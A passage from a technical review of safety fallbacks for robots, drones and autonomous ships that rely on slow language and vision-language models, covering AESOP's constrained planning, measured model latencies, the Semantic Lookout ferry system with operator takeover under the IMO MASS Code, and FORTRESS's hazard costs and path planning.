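| uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for the first K steps | every pair of recovery trajectories | They are identical while the model is thinking |

T is the planning horizon and K is the longest time the slow model may take, both counted in steps. The last two rows are called consensus constraints. The first comes from the predecessor and ensures that normal flight never closes the last escape route. The second is new and makes all escape routes share their first K steps before they branch, so the robot can start to escape before the model has chosen a destination.

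The optimization objective includes only the nominal trajectory. The recovery trajectories affect normal flight only when the drone's preferred next step would make one of them impossible.

### The drone example step by step

The simulated drone plans in 0.1-second steps, with T = 4 s (40 steps) and K = 1.5 s (15 steps). Its two recovery sets are the parking lot and the field.

Until the detector raises an alarm, the controller solves the problem ten times a second and applies the first input of the nominal plan. In one published run, the alarm comes at 2.5 seconds. The controller then freezes the current list of options and queries the language model.

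A tenth of a second later, the planner solves the problem again with 14 shared steps and a horizon of 39, then with 13 and 38, and so on. The drone descends and slows down as this repeats. It slows because the constraints rule out approaching one site so fast that the other becomes unreachable, not because it was programmed to brake at an alarm.

The model's answer has to arrive by 4.0 seconds, when the shared steps run out, and an earlier answer takes effect at once. If the answer is the field, the controller drops the parking lot and plans only for the field, with 26 steps left to get there. The drone reaches the field by 6.6 seconds at the latest, which is T + 1 steps after the alarm. If the answer is "continue", the controller restores the full horizon and the drone speeds up again.

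The longer the model takes to decide, the less time the drone has to reach a landing zone. In a second version of the simulation, the drone may not exceed 1.5 m/s along any axis, and its landing zones lie in two groups about 5 m apart. After 15 shared steps, it has 2.6 seconds left, in which it can travel at most 3.9 m. To keep both groups open, it must be within 3.9 m of each when the routes branch. This leaves a 2.8 m stretch between the groups where it can wait. If the model needed more than about 2.4 seconds, the drone could not stay within reach of both groups, and the controller would have to give up one before asking the model. These figures treat the zones as points and ignore acceleration, so the real margins differ, but the trade-off is the same. A longer horizon leaves more time, but the controller must then rely on its predictions further into the future.

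The controller solves several versions of the problem, each with a different combination of at least two landing zones, and keeps the feasible solution with the lowest objective value. It doesn't search for the ideal combination. The whole process runs about 42 times a second on the drone's computer.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the AESOP paper assumes that the planning problem has a solution at the start of the flight for at least one set of recovery routes. Under that assumption, the robot always respects its state and input limits, and at least one intervention is feasible at every moment. The theorem also guarantees that if the model chooses intervention y, the robot is in recovery set Rᵧ from T + 1 steps after the alarm onward.

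The proof reuses the previous plan to show that a problem solvable at one step is also solvable at the next. After the robot executes the first input, the rest of each recovery plan still leads from its new position to the recovery set. The controller needs one extra input to fill the horizon, and a suitable one exists because, once the robot is in a recovery set, some permitted input can always keep it there. After an alarm, the horizon shrinks with every step, so the controller doesn't need the extra input, and every option available at the alarm remains available until the model answers.

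Before an alarm, the proof guarantees only that at least one recovery route stays available. Suppose two routes share their first 15 steps. After the drone takes one step, they share only 14 more. If the controller can't extend the shared part back to 15, it has to drop one of the routes. A single route doesn't have to match another, so it can't be lost this way. In the worst case, an alarm could leave the model with a choice between "continue" and one landing site. Sinha and colleagues found that several options usually stayed open in practice.

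The guarantee also depends on the dynamics f being exact. The predecessor's proof allowed for bounded wind and sensing errors, but AESOP's does not. In the hardware flights, the controller's model left out ground effect, the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface, which pushed the drone upward as it tried to land on its alternative site. The position-tracking system also had a blind spot at that point, and the drone made a small jump before it landed. Neither problem did any damage, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

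The weakest assumption is that the model always answers within K steps. For the hardware flights, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of the response times, so about one answer in 20 would arrive too late. Over 20 independent alarms, the chance of at least one late answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. No answers came late in the flights. If one had, the recovery plans would have diverged with no rule for choosing among them. The paper leaves the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work.

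Finally, people must define the recovery sets beforehand, and the theorem covers only whether the robot reaches the chosen one. If the model answers "continue" above a burning roof, the drone can land in the fire and the proof still holds. At its measured detection rate of 89%, GPT-4 would fail to call for an intervention in 11 of every 100 dangerous anomalies it assessed.

### Results in simulation, in flight and on the road

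In the main experiment, a dangerous anomaly occurred at a random moment between one and four seconds into each of 500 simulated flights. In all 500, AESOP reached the landing zone the language model had chosen. The predecessor's planner, which did not allow for the model's delay, did so in 23%. A naive planner that looked for an escape route only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

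The 100% follows largely from the design, since the simulated model never took longer than the 1.5 seconds AESOP had allowed for. It does show that the method tolerates some error in the dynamics model f, because the controller planned with a simplified linear model of the drone while the simulator used the full dynamics. The 23% comes from running the predecessor in a way it wasn't built for. As published, it starts its fallback as soon as the alarm sounds, but in this comparison it flew on normally until the language model had answered. The difference between 23% and 100% therefore measures the effect of ignoring the delay, not how often the original method crashes.

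The 100% recovery rate and the 89% detection rate come from different systems. The 1.5-second limit came from an earlier study of short conversational queries to GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 took on average more than four times as long as the drone's planning horizon. The hardware flights used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was faster but caught only 82% of dangerous anomalies in the written tests and raised false alarms on 28% of harmless ones.

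The real drone flew at no more than 1 m/s with a ten-second horizon. It was meant to land on a red box, with a blue box and a hovering zone as alternatives. It pulled back, waited, and landed on the blue box when another drone was sitting on the red one, and it went to the hovering zone when both boxes were occupied. Detecting objects and solving the planning problem each took about 0.025 seconds, roughly as long as the embedding. The paper describes these flights case by case and gives no success rate. An external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, which a delivery drone outdoors would have to estimate for itself.

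The driving tests in the CARLA simulator measured only detection, so no car changed its path. A detector based on Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, caught 95% of the misleading signs and lights with a 5% false alarm rate, but only after the researchers corrected the scene descriptions by hand. With uncorrected descriptions from the object detector, its accuracy was 70% at best. A detector that embedded the camera images directly needed no descriptions and caught 86% at the same false alarm rate. When its cache contained no images from the test routes, however, its false alarm rate rose to 57% because it treated unfamiliar scenery as anomalous.

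### How long current models take

Newer models still take time to respond. *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) timed cloud models that chose one highway driving action per query. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) ran VLMs locally for a simulated drone. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) timed a small reasoning model on a Jetson AGX Orin, the same type of computer AESOP's drone used. The last column shows how far a drone at 2.5 m/s would fly in the average response time.

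| Model and setting | Source | Average time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, cloud, step by step | Sinha and colleagues | 3.1 s | 8 m |
| GPT-4, cloud, step by step | Sinha and colleagues | 18.9 s | 47 m |
| GPT-5.4 mini, cloud | Qiu and Schotten | 0.97 s | 2.4 m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cloud | Qiu and Schotten | 2.05 s | 5 m |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, cloud | Qiu and Schotten | 20.3 s | 51 m |
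| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B), local | Sodre and colleagues | 5.6 s | 14 m |
| Qwen3-4B, onboard, up to 256 tokens of reasoning | Iqbal | 26.4 s | 66 m |
| Qwen3-4B, onboard and sharing the computer with vision software, up to 640 tokens | Iqbal | 92.5 s | 231 m |

The tasks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Much of the spread between models comes from output length. GPT-5.4 mini produced about 30 tokens per decision, while DeepSeek-v4-flash produced about 1,370.

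Speed alone is also a poor reason to choose a model. Sodre and colleagues damaged half of the visual markers their drone used for navigation. The fastest VLM, Moondream, answered in 0.7 seconds but gave a valid reply only 1.4% of the time, and the drone completed 17% of its missions. With Llama 3.2 Vision, the slowest of the three, the drone completed 79%. These figures come from few trials.

AESOP needs an upper limit on reasoning time, which an average doesn't provide. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which covers inputs that make a model reason for far longer than usual, recommends a hard cap on time and output length, with a switch to a simpler policy when the model approaches the cap. Such a cap would give AESOP a real value for K, but it would leave some reasoning unfinished, which can lead to many more mistakes. In Iqbal's tests, the robot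 entered a closed corridor in 25% of runs when the small model had to answer at once, compared with 1% with full reasoning.

### Planning without a limit on the answer time

Iqbal's own solution needs no limit, because the robot stops waiting at a deadline its controller calculates. The simulated robot drives through a building while the model interprets a corridor sign or a delivery request. The controller considers possible braking times from 0 to 10 seconds ahead. For each one, it predicts the robot's path if it keeps driving until then and brakes, widens that path to allow for errors, and checks it against the walls and the pedestrians' predicted positions. The latest braking time that passes is the deadline, when the robot brakes whether or not the model has answered. If an answer arrives in time, the robot adopts the new route only after it passes the same check.

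In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anything while it was moving. Driving until the deadline, instead of stopping as soon as the model started running, cut late arrivals by up to 64%. But in 23% of the missions in the main round, pedestrians walked into the robot after it had stopped. Iqbal had programmed them never to step aside, though real people usually would. Even so, a stop in a busy corridor doesn't count as a recovery set in AESOP, because the robot doesn't stay safe there. The method also has only one escape route, braking, where AESOP keeps several, and braking wouldn't suit a car in a fast lane.

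A ship can often wait more safely. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), the system holds the vessel in position and alerts the remote operators if the model times out or gives an unusable answer. This is one way to add the timeout rule that AESOP lacks.

Qiu and Schotten instead have the LLM decide in advance. Their software generates several possible futures for a car on a highway, including ones in which a neighbouring car cuts in or brakes hard, and the LLM picks one. The choice comes with an expiry time, a backup action and conditions that ordinary code can check, such as a gap of at least 12 metres to the car in front. If a condition fails or the time runs out, the car takes the backup action and the system asks for a new choice. With GPT-5.4 mini, the model calls needed to replace a choice took about four seconds. The average speed fell from 73 km/h when choices were valid for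 one second to 69 km/h when they were valid for four.

There is little evidence that this is safe. Each setting had only ten short runs, and nearly every system completed them without a collision, including LLMs that chose each action only when it was needed. One of these LLMs took 20 seconds per decision, which suggests that the simulated traffic was paused while it ran. The results show that a choice can remain usable for several seconds on an ordinary highway, but not how the system responds to a sudden hazard.

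In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid the time limit by sorting actions according to whether the robot can undo them. Their Moon rover carries out reversible actions without verification. Before an irreversible one, such as pulling a module out of a powered unit, it must verify every precondition by measurement. They prove that, if the measurements are sound, no irreversible action runs on a false precondition. The proof assumes nothing about the planner, so a slow answer can delay a repair but can't make it dangerous. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound measurements, the rover took no hazardous actions, while a rule that acted on unverified assumptions took them in 7%. This works because a rover can usually stand still while it checks, but for a drone in flight, waiting can itself have irreversible effects.

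A drone can sometimes turn back if the VLM answers too late. In the study by Sodre and colleagues, the drone slows down while the VLM processes an image, and the software stores where the camera took it. If the answer is "turn left" and the drone has already passed the junction, it returns to the stored position and turns there. This corrects a missed turn, but it would be a poor response to a fire at the junction because it would take the drone back towards the fire.

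AESOP also uses a fixed list of recovery sets, which Ganai and colleagues replace with landing spots that a VLM proposes. In *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026), the language model adjusts the costs in a route search to steer the path away from undesirable areas, and MPC then follows the route. In CARLA, this reduced sideways deviation by up to 45% compared with two MPC baselines. However, costs only discourage a path, so unlike AESOP's constraints, they don't ensure that the car still has an escape route when the model's answer comes late.

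## Choosing a temporary maneuver until a person takes over

AESOP's drone flies to a landing site and lands without human help, but under a new international code for autonomous ships, a person should always be able to take over, and only the ship's master may approve a change to the voyage plan. The replanner therefore only has to keep the ship safe until somebody takes control, but the wait can be much longer than the few seconds AESOP allows for its language model.

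### How long a takeover takes

For cars, ISO 21959:2020 defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request until manual driving starts. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) measures it only until the driver's first conscious input, because drivers may grab the wheel by reflex. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) notes that earlier studies recommended giving drivers 3 to 5 seconds, but that figure came from experts who were only waiting for the request. Taking over is harder for drivers who have been typing or watching a video, and they may not have noticed everything important even after they take the wheel.

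Takeovers on ships seem to be slower. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) collects the few available results. Experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. A survey about merchant ships by Wróbel and colleagues gave estimates of minutes, partly because an officer may first have to walk to the controls. A cargo ship at 12 knots covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in three minutes.

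The person who takes over may also be in a remote operations center ashore and responsible for several ships. In a study by Veitch and colleagues, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also made a difference. People who only monitor a system also tend to lose track of what it is doing. According to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), they may then misunderstand its limits and miss a short window for retaking control.

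A boat that holds position while it waits for a person to take over can remain close to a burning dock or obstruct other vessels in a shipping channel. Christensen and colleagues showed raters ten harbor scenes with a flag that warns of divers, and the raters agreed that holding position was acceptable in only one.

### From a camera image to a numbered path

Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout to choose a vessel's maneuver until a human operator takes over. A VLM selects from short paths drawn on the camera image, including the option to hold position. As in AESOP, the slow model runs only after a fast detector raises an alert. They tested the system on milliAmpere1, a five-metre electric ferry prototype.

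After an alert, the software takes one image from the forward camera, and a segmentation network labels every pixel as water or not water. For each water pixel u, the software then calculates the clearance

D(u) = min ‖q − u‖ over all non-water pixels q,

which is the distance in the image to the nearest shore, boat or other object.

Next, it generates straight paths that fan out ahead of the bow and works out where each one would appear in the image. It keeps a path only if every visible point is on water and has a clearance of at least 40 pixels. Because 40 pixels span less water near the bow than far ahead, the real margin is smallest where the boat has the least time to react. Radar or lidar could supply the actual distances.

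The software selects up to 15 paths with well-separated endpoints from those that pass the clearance check, numbers them and draws them on the image. Option 0 means holding position (station-keeping). The VLM receives only this image and a prompt, which tells it to prefer 0 when uncertain. It returns an option number, a confidence value and three short phrases describing what it sees, why that matters and what to do. The boat holds position if no path passes the check, or after a timeout or an unusable answer.

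A VLM can give different answers for the same image, so in the offline tests Christensen and colleagues queried each model three times and used a path only if at least two answers agreed. Otherwise, they defaulted to holding position. The live system queries the model only once.

The boat may drift while the model is running, so the software fixes the paths in world coordinates at the moment of the alert. A waypoint follower then steers along the chosen path at one knot (about 0.5 m/s), half the boat's normal speed. The system chooses only once per alert, so if the hazard moves or the VLM has chosen badly, the operator has to correct it.

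The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The command sent to the thrusters is

τ = (1 − α)·τₘ + (0.5 + 0.5α)·τₕ,

where τₘ is the autopilot's command, τₕ is the joystick's, and α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time once the operator moves the joystick past a threshold. At α = 0 the joystick already counts at half strength, and at α = 1 the autopilot has no influence. Suppose the autopilot is pushing the boat forward and the operator pulls back equally hard. The two commands cancel when 1 − α = 0.5 + 0.5α, or α = 1/3. For the first third of the transition, the thrusters still push the boat forward. The blend makes the handover smooth, and the autopilot can resume if the link to shore drops, but the operator gets full control only at the end of the transition.

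### The test on 40 harbor scenes

The test used 40 images from the boat's camera, ten for each of four hazards. The diver flags and the people in the water were real, but Christensen and colleagues used an image model to add the fires and the signs, such as keep-out notices, to ordinary harbor pictures. They tested 21 model configurations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025.

The first test measured how well each model described the scene. Recognizing the hazard counted for half the score, and explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible action counted for a quarter each. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.87 out of 1 and took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 took under 6 seconds and scored 0.83, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5 also did the grading, so the lead of OpenAI's models over the others may partly reflect grader bias, although the company behind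 each answer was hidden from the grader.

At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. The best path selector was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, which took about 16 seconds. Its choice was acceptable in 68% of scenes (95% confidence interval 52 to 80%). Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45% (31 to 60%), and always taking the path farthest to starboard (right) in 50% (35 to 65%).

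These intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. GPT-5 was also the best of 21 configurations on these same 40 scenes, so luck probably contributed to its score. Its lead over the starboard rule was clearer when only the raters' favorite options counted. GPT-5 chose one of those in 48% of scenes, compared with 13% for keeping to starboard, but holding position was a favorite in 38%.

The results also differ greatly between hazards:

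| Hazard | Images | GPT-5's description score | GPT-5's choice acceptable | Holding position acceptable | Keeping to starboard acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | AI-edited | 0.97 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sign | AI-edited | 0.98 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Person in the water | Real | 0.92 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Diver flag | Real | 0.51 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

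On the 20 edited images, GPT-5 made an acceptable choice 16 times, while keeping to starboard would have been acceptable six times. On the 20 real images, the starboard rule did better, with 14 acceptable choices to GPT-5's 11. GPT-5's overall advantage therefore comes entirely from the edited images. The image model may have added hazards that were unusually easy to see. Fires and written signs may also be easier to recognize than a distant swimmer. The test can't separate these explanations because no hazard appears in both kinds of image.

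### Why a good description can lead to a bad path

GPT-4.1 described the scenes almost as well as the best model, but its choices for moving the boat were no better than always holding position. Both were acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and their rates also match within each of the four hazards. Most likely, GPT-4.1 nearly always chose option 0 (holding position), or its three answers disagreed and the system defaulted to that option.

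The overall scores of 0.87 for description and 68% for path choice are an imprecise measure of the gap between the two skills. A description can earn partial credit, including half marks for recognizing a generic hazard, while a path is either acceptable or not. The scenes with people in the water are better evidence. In those scenes, GPT-5 with low effort scored 0.92 for its descriptions, but only half of its path choices were acceptable.

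This is partly because "keep well clear of the swimmer" is good advice in almost any such scene, while path 11 is right only in one particular image. To choose it, the VLM has to locate the swimmer, judge the distance and work out how close each numbered line passes. In Rudas and Kuzmenko's test, small VLMs were poor at judging distances to people. Sometimes the best maneuver isn't among the options, because every path is straight and leads forward, so the boat can't back away or turn around. The raters had to choose from the same options.

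In the scenes with diver flags, the models often failed earlier, at recognizing the hazard. The flag is small, blue and white, and Christensen and colleagues had mounted it, unusually, on a blue buoy. Many models mistook it for an ordinary buoy or background clutter, and even GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored only about 0.6 on these scenes. The flag may also be rare in the models' training data.

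An operator might not notice such a mistake from the model's text. A small version of GPT-5 scored 0.08 for recognizing the hazard in the flag scenes but 0.59 for its proposed action, because general advice such as slowing down and keeping clear suits most situations. An operator who read that advice could assume the system had recognized the flag, then take over and steer toward the divers.

### Simulated fires and harbor runs

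For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues marked the fire's location and simulated a minute of travel along the path GPT-5 had chosen. After 10 seconds, the boat was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire, since every path starts by going forward. After 60 seconds, it was on average 3.5 metres farther away, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther. The best scene accounts for more than half of that average. In the other nine, the boat ended up about 1.7 metres farther away on average. Keeping to starboard brought the boat 2.9 metres closer on average, so GPT-5 chose better directions than that. But in most scenes, its path gained little distance compared with holding position.

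The simulation also started when the boat began to move, so it left out the time the VLM needed to answer. Semantic Lookout assumes the boat is at rest when the alert comes. A moving boat would need a controller that slows it down while the VLM answers, as AESOP's does.

The team then ran the system five times in a harbor with a real diver flag. In one run, the VLM chose a path down the middle of the channel, to the left of the buoy, and the operator took over and steered to a dock. The software and the joystick override worked, but the chosen model, GPT-5 at medium effort, took about 30 seconds to answer.

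If an operator can take over in 20 seconds, that answer comes too late to help. GPT-5 with low effort would leave about four seconds for the maneuver, and GPT-4.1 would leave about 14. The boat travels two metres in four seconds. On a merchant ship, where a takeover lasts minutes, even a 30-second answer could help. Christensen and colleagues recommend using a model that answers in under 10 seconds, repeating the query as the scene changes, and calling a slower model only when there is time.

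All five participants took over safely, including three who had never driven a boat. The runs didn't measure how long a takeover lasts, because staff brought each participant to the controls only after the boat had started its maneuver. Several participants couldn't tell whether the boat was acting on its own or only making a suggestion, and they found the VLM's text too long to read under pressure. They wanted the hazard and the planned path drawn on the camera view.

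The team also raised the alerts by hand in these runs. In a separate test, the automatic detector caught all ten artificial hazards and raised false alarms on about 4% of ordinary images. It checks every one to two seconds, so at that rate, if its errors were independent, it would call an operator unnecessarily every 25 to 50 seconds on average, and one person could hardly supervise several ships.

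### The code for autonomous ships

Christensen and colleagues designed Semantic Lookout around a 2024 draft of the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the final version in May 2026. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but is non-mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. A working group was due to start planning a trial phase for the current code in December 2026.

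The MASS Code covers cargo ships. According to *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026), the IMO has postponed the question of passenger vessels, so the code does not currently cover a ferry like milliAmpere1.

The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the adopted text of the code. A ship that leaves its operational envelope, the limits within which the whole vessel can operate safely, "should enter a predefined fallback state" and be able to notify its operators. If only one system leaves its own operational design domain, the ship is in a degraded state under the code but may carry on while it stays within its envelope. An unfamiliar camera image would therefore not always require a fallback.

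The response to leaving the envelope should also be "predefined and able to be tested". Holding position meets that requirement. Semantic Lookout is a harder case because it generates its paths after the alert and a VLM picks one. Christensen and colleagues argue that it qualifies because every path is a short, slow movement within limits approved in advance. The national authority that certifies a ship would have to accept that argument.

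The draft code required that operators could override the navigation system "at all times". The final version's section on overrides omits those words but still calls for a simple, independent means that allows "control to be taken immediately". Semantic Lookout's joystick acts immediately but takes full control only gradually, so a strict reading might require a faster transition. The code also bars the navigation system from changing the voyage plan without the master's approval. Semantic Lookout makes only a short detour and does not change the plan.

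Finally, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume responsibility. The code doesn't specify how much time is enough, so a designer has to work out how long the fallback must keep a particular ship safe. It will need to be longer for an officer asleep two decks below than for an operator already watching the camera feed.

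## Finding a new safe destination and a path to it

AESOP and Semantic Lookout both choose from a short list of options, and a spreading fire can make every option unusable. Ganai and colleagues built FORTRESS, which finds new destinations during the flight, works out which places are dangerous, and plans a path around them. An engineer still has to describe the acceptable kinds of fallback, such as landing on a roof, but doesn't have to list individual roofs.

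### From a phrase to a landing point

While the drone flies normally, FORTRESS sends a camera image to Molmo, a VLM that can point at things in pictures. In one simulated city, FORTRESS prompted it to point to "empty, horizontal building roofs", and it returned seven points. Each point is a pair of numbers from 0 to 100 that give its position across and down the image.

A depth camera then supplies the distance d to whatever is at that point. The position relative to the camera is

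X = d·(u − a)/f, Y = d·(v − b)/f, Z = d,

where (u, v) is the pixel, (a, b) is the center of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the image is 640 by 480 pixels, f is 600, and Molmo marks the point (32.4, 51.2), which is pixel (207, 246). If the depth reading is 20 m, the roof is 20 m ahead, 3.8 m to the left and 0.2 m below the camera's axis. The software combines this with the drone's own position to get map coordinates and stores them as a possible goal.

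The depth reading is often the least reliable part. If Molmo's point lies just past the edge of the roof, the camera measures the distance to the street, and the goal can be tens of metres off. Sometimes the camera returns no reading. *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) used a depth camera from the same series as the one on FORTRESS's drone. In its recorded indoor flights, a single pixel had a valid depth reading in only about 15% of frames, because it often fell on a surface that was reflective, featureless or out of range. FORTRESS's simulated tests avoided this problem because the simulator supplied the depth.

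Tayar and colleagues have the VLM name a region in a 3 × 3 grid instead of a pixel. The software aims for the region's center at its median depth, which gave a valid goal in every replayed frame. The drone came within 20 cm of its target in 13 of 15 indoor flights, and the median query took 0.79 s on its onboard computer. But with the camera in the example above, each region is about 7 m wide at 20 m, so its center could miss a small roof.

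In their tests, when the prompt named a fire extinguisher that was out of view, the model correctly reported it as not visible in 66% of frames, but in the rest it chose a region anyway, usually the center. If every roof is occupied, a request for an empty one could produce a false goal in the same way. The software accepts a goal only after three matching answers in a row, which takes at least four seconds at one query every two seconds. This removes isolated mistakes, but not a wrong answer that the model gives three times in a row.

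### Turning a list of dangers into costs

FORTRESS also uses a language model to identify what the drone should avoid. Before the flight, or when the drone enters a new area, the model lists things that could go wrong there, in phrases of up to four words. Ganai and colleagues call these failure modes. Llama 4 Scout listed 50 for a city drone, including "Near Human", "Nearby Fire" and "Loose Debris".

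An embedding model turns each failure mode φ into a vector, as it does with scene descriptions in AESOP. AESOP's detector measures how far a scene is from normal experience, while FORTRESS measures how close it is to a particular danger. For every stored description of a safe scene, with vector eᵢ, the software computes sim(eᵢ, φ). Despite its name, "sim" is a distance in this paper, so a smaller value means that the description is closer to the failure mode. The threshold is

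Δ(φ) = the α-quantile of sim(eᵢ, φ) over all safe descriptions,

which means that only a small share α of the safe descriptions lie closer to the failure mode than Δ(φ).

To judge a location x, an object detector lists everything within a fixed radius of it, and the embedding model turns that list into a vector e(x). The cost of being there is

θ(x, φ) = Δ(φ) − sim(e(x), φ).

A positive cost means the surroundings resemble the failure mode more closely than almost all of the safe descriptions did, so the drone should stay away.

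Take the failure mode "Worker Injury" with α = 5%, and suppose the threshold comes out at 0.40. The distances in this table are invented:

| What the detector reports | Distance to "Worker Injury" | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0.47 | −0.07 | Allowed |
| Person | 0.44 | −0.04 | Allowed |
| Person on a ladder | 0.31 | +0.09 | Avoid |

Calibrating on safe descriptions also makes useless failure modes mostly harmless. Llama's list includes "Tall Building Nearby", which is true of almost any flight through a city. The safe descriptions are close to that phrase, so its threshold is low and it rarely blocks anything. But calibration can also hide a real danger, because FORTRESS will treat people on ladders as normal if many of the safe descriptions mention them.

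Each failure mode has its own threshold, so false alarms add up. With 10 failure modes at α = 5%, about 40% of safe places would trigger at least one false alarm if the errors were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The errors probably overlap, so the true figure should be lower. To be sure of keeping the overall false alarm rate under 5% with 50 failure modes, an engineer would have to set α to 0.1% for each, which requires about a thousand safe descriptions.

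### How well the costs identify danger

Ganai and colleagues tested eight embedding models on written scenes for drones, boats and cars, and on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe scenes classified correctly and the share of dangerous scenes classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

With the best embedding models, FORTRESS scored above 0.90 on the boat and car scenes. On the ANYmal data, the score ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 depending on the embedding model. The best reasoning model, given only the scene description and asked whether the scene was safe, scored 0.87.

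On real robot data, the main advantage of embeddings is speed. A safety check with embeddings took 0.011 s, while the prompted models took 0.5 to 3.2 s. A poorly chosen embedding model would make FORTRESS much less accurate than prompting, so engineers would need some labelled dangerous scenes from their own robot to choose the model.

The list of failure modes also matters. When the researchers replaced it with the single reference word "Safe", the method performed poorly. Accuracy generally rose as they increased the list from 1 to 50 failure modes, and OpenAI's large embedding model consistently reached an AUC above 0.95 on the drone scenes. But AUC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a drone would have with 50 failure modes and one fixed α.

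### Planning for the worst point on the path

After an alarm, FORTRESS takes a stored goal g and looks for a path x₁, …, x_T that solves

Θ* = min over paths ( max over t and h of θ(xₜ, h) ).

Here h stands for any failure mode or an ordinary collision. The path must start at the drone's current position, follow the drone's dynamics and end within distance ρ of g. If Θ* ≤ 0, no point on the path exceeds any threshold, and the drone can fly it. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem because the path must reach one region while avoiding others.

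The formula uses the maximum so that safe stretches can't make up for a dangerous one. Suppose route A has costs of −0.30, +0.09 and −0.30 along the way, and route B has −0.04, −0.07 and −0.04. Route A has the lower average, −0.17 against −0.05, but it passes the person on the ladder. The minimax rule chooses route B because its worst cost is −0.04, compared with +0.09 for route A.

Ganai and colleagues use a planner that is simpler than the formula, called a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT). It grows a tree of short random steps from the drone's position and keeps only those that stay in allowed space. Any path it returns meets every threshold but may not have the lowest worst cost. If it finds no path, a safe one may still exist, because a random search can miss a narrow gap.

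A planner that checks only the ends of each step can also miss a hazard between them. Two waypoints may both lie outside a circular danger zone while the straight line between them cuts through it. The paper prevents this with a limit on the step length Δx. Let l be the radius of the zone, η the farthest the drone strays from its planned path, and η′ a slightly larger margin that the planner adds to the radius. In the worst case, both waypoints are at a distance l + η′ from the hazard, and the midpoint between them must stay more than l + η away. By Pythagoras, this requires

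(Δx/2)² < (l + η′)² − (l + η)².

In the drone tests, l was 0.1 m for physical objects. If we assume η = 0.05 m and η′ = 0.10 m, the steps must be shorter than about 0.26 m. The drone's planner used steps of 0.1 m. A second condition, Δx < ρ − η, keeps the path from stepping over the goal.

This proof covers only a drone following a path the planner has already found, and assumes the detector has located the hazards correctly. It doesn't guarantee that a path exists when the detector raises an alarm. AESOP's constraints do, but only for landing sites that people have approved beforehand.

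### Results in simulation and on a drone

The simulated tests in CARLA placed people, fire engines, traffic cones and cars on some city roofs. FORTRESS produced safe plans more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP, which only kept 2 m away from physical objects, planned landings close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. A planner based on Safe-Lang, an earlier system that identifies hazards from spoken or written instructions, kept 4 m away from every detected object and often found no path at all.

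Ganai and colleagues gave both baselines FORTRESS's landing points and path planner, and replaced Safe-Lang's human instructions with an object detector. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of telling dangerous objects from harmless ones. It doesn't show how the unmodified baselines would have performed, and it covers only landing on roofs.

In a hardware demonstration, the drone had a choice of five model buildings. One had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, one was on fire, and one had two parked vehicles. The other two were an empty roof and a roof garden, and the drone landed on the garden. FORTRESS did most of the slow work before the alarm:

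| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Mark landing points with Molmo | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List failure modes | Before the alarm | 3.7 s (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 15.7 s (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Calibrate the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check a scene for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan the path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

The planning time had a standard deviation of 0.55 s, so some plans probably took two seconds or more.

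### Old goals, moving hazards and unnamed objects

Goals prepared in advance can be out of date. A drone at 2.5 m/s flies more than 14 m during one Molmo query, and people may have walked onto the roof since the camera took the picture. FORTRESS therefore checks its goals again. In the hardware test, it discarded any goal with a hazard within the normal avoidance radius plus half a metre. In simulation, it repeated the detection and replanned after at most 15 steps, because the detectors were unreliable from far away. These checks work only once the drone is close enough for its detector to recognize the new hazard.

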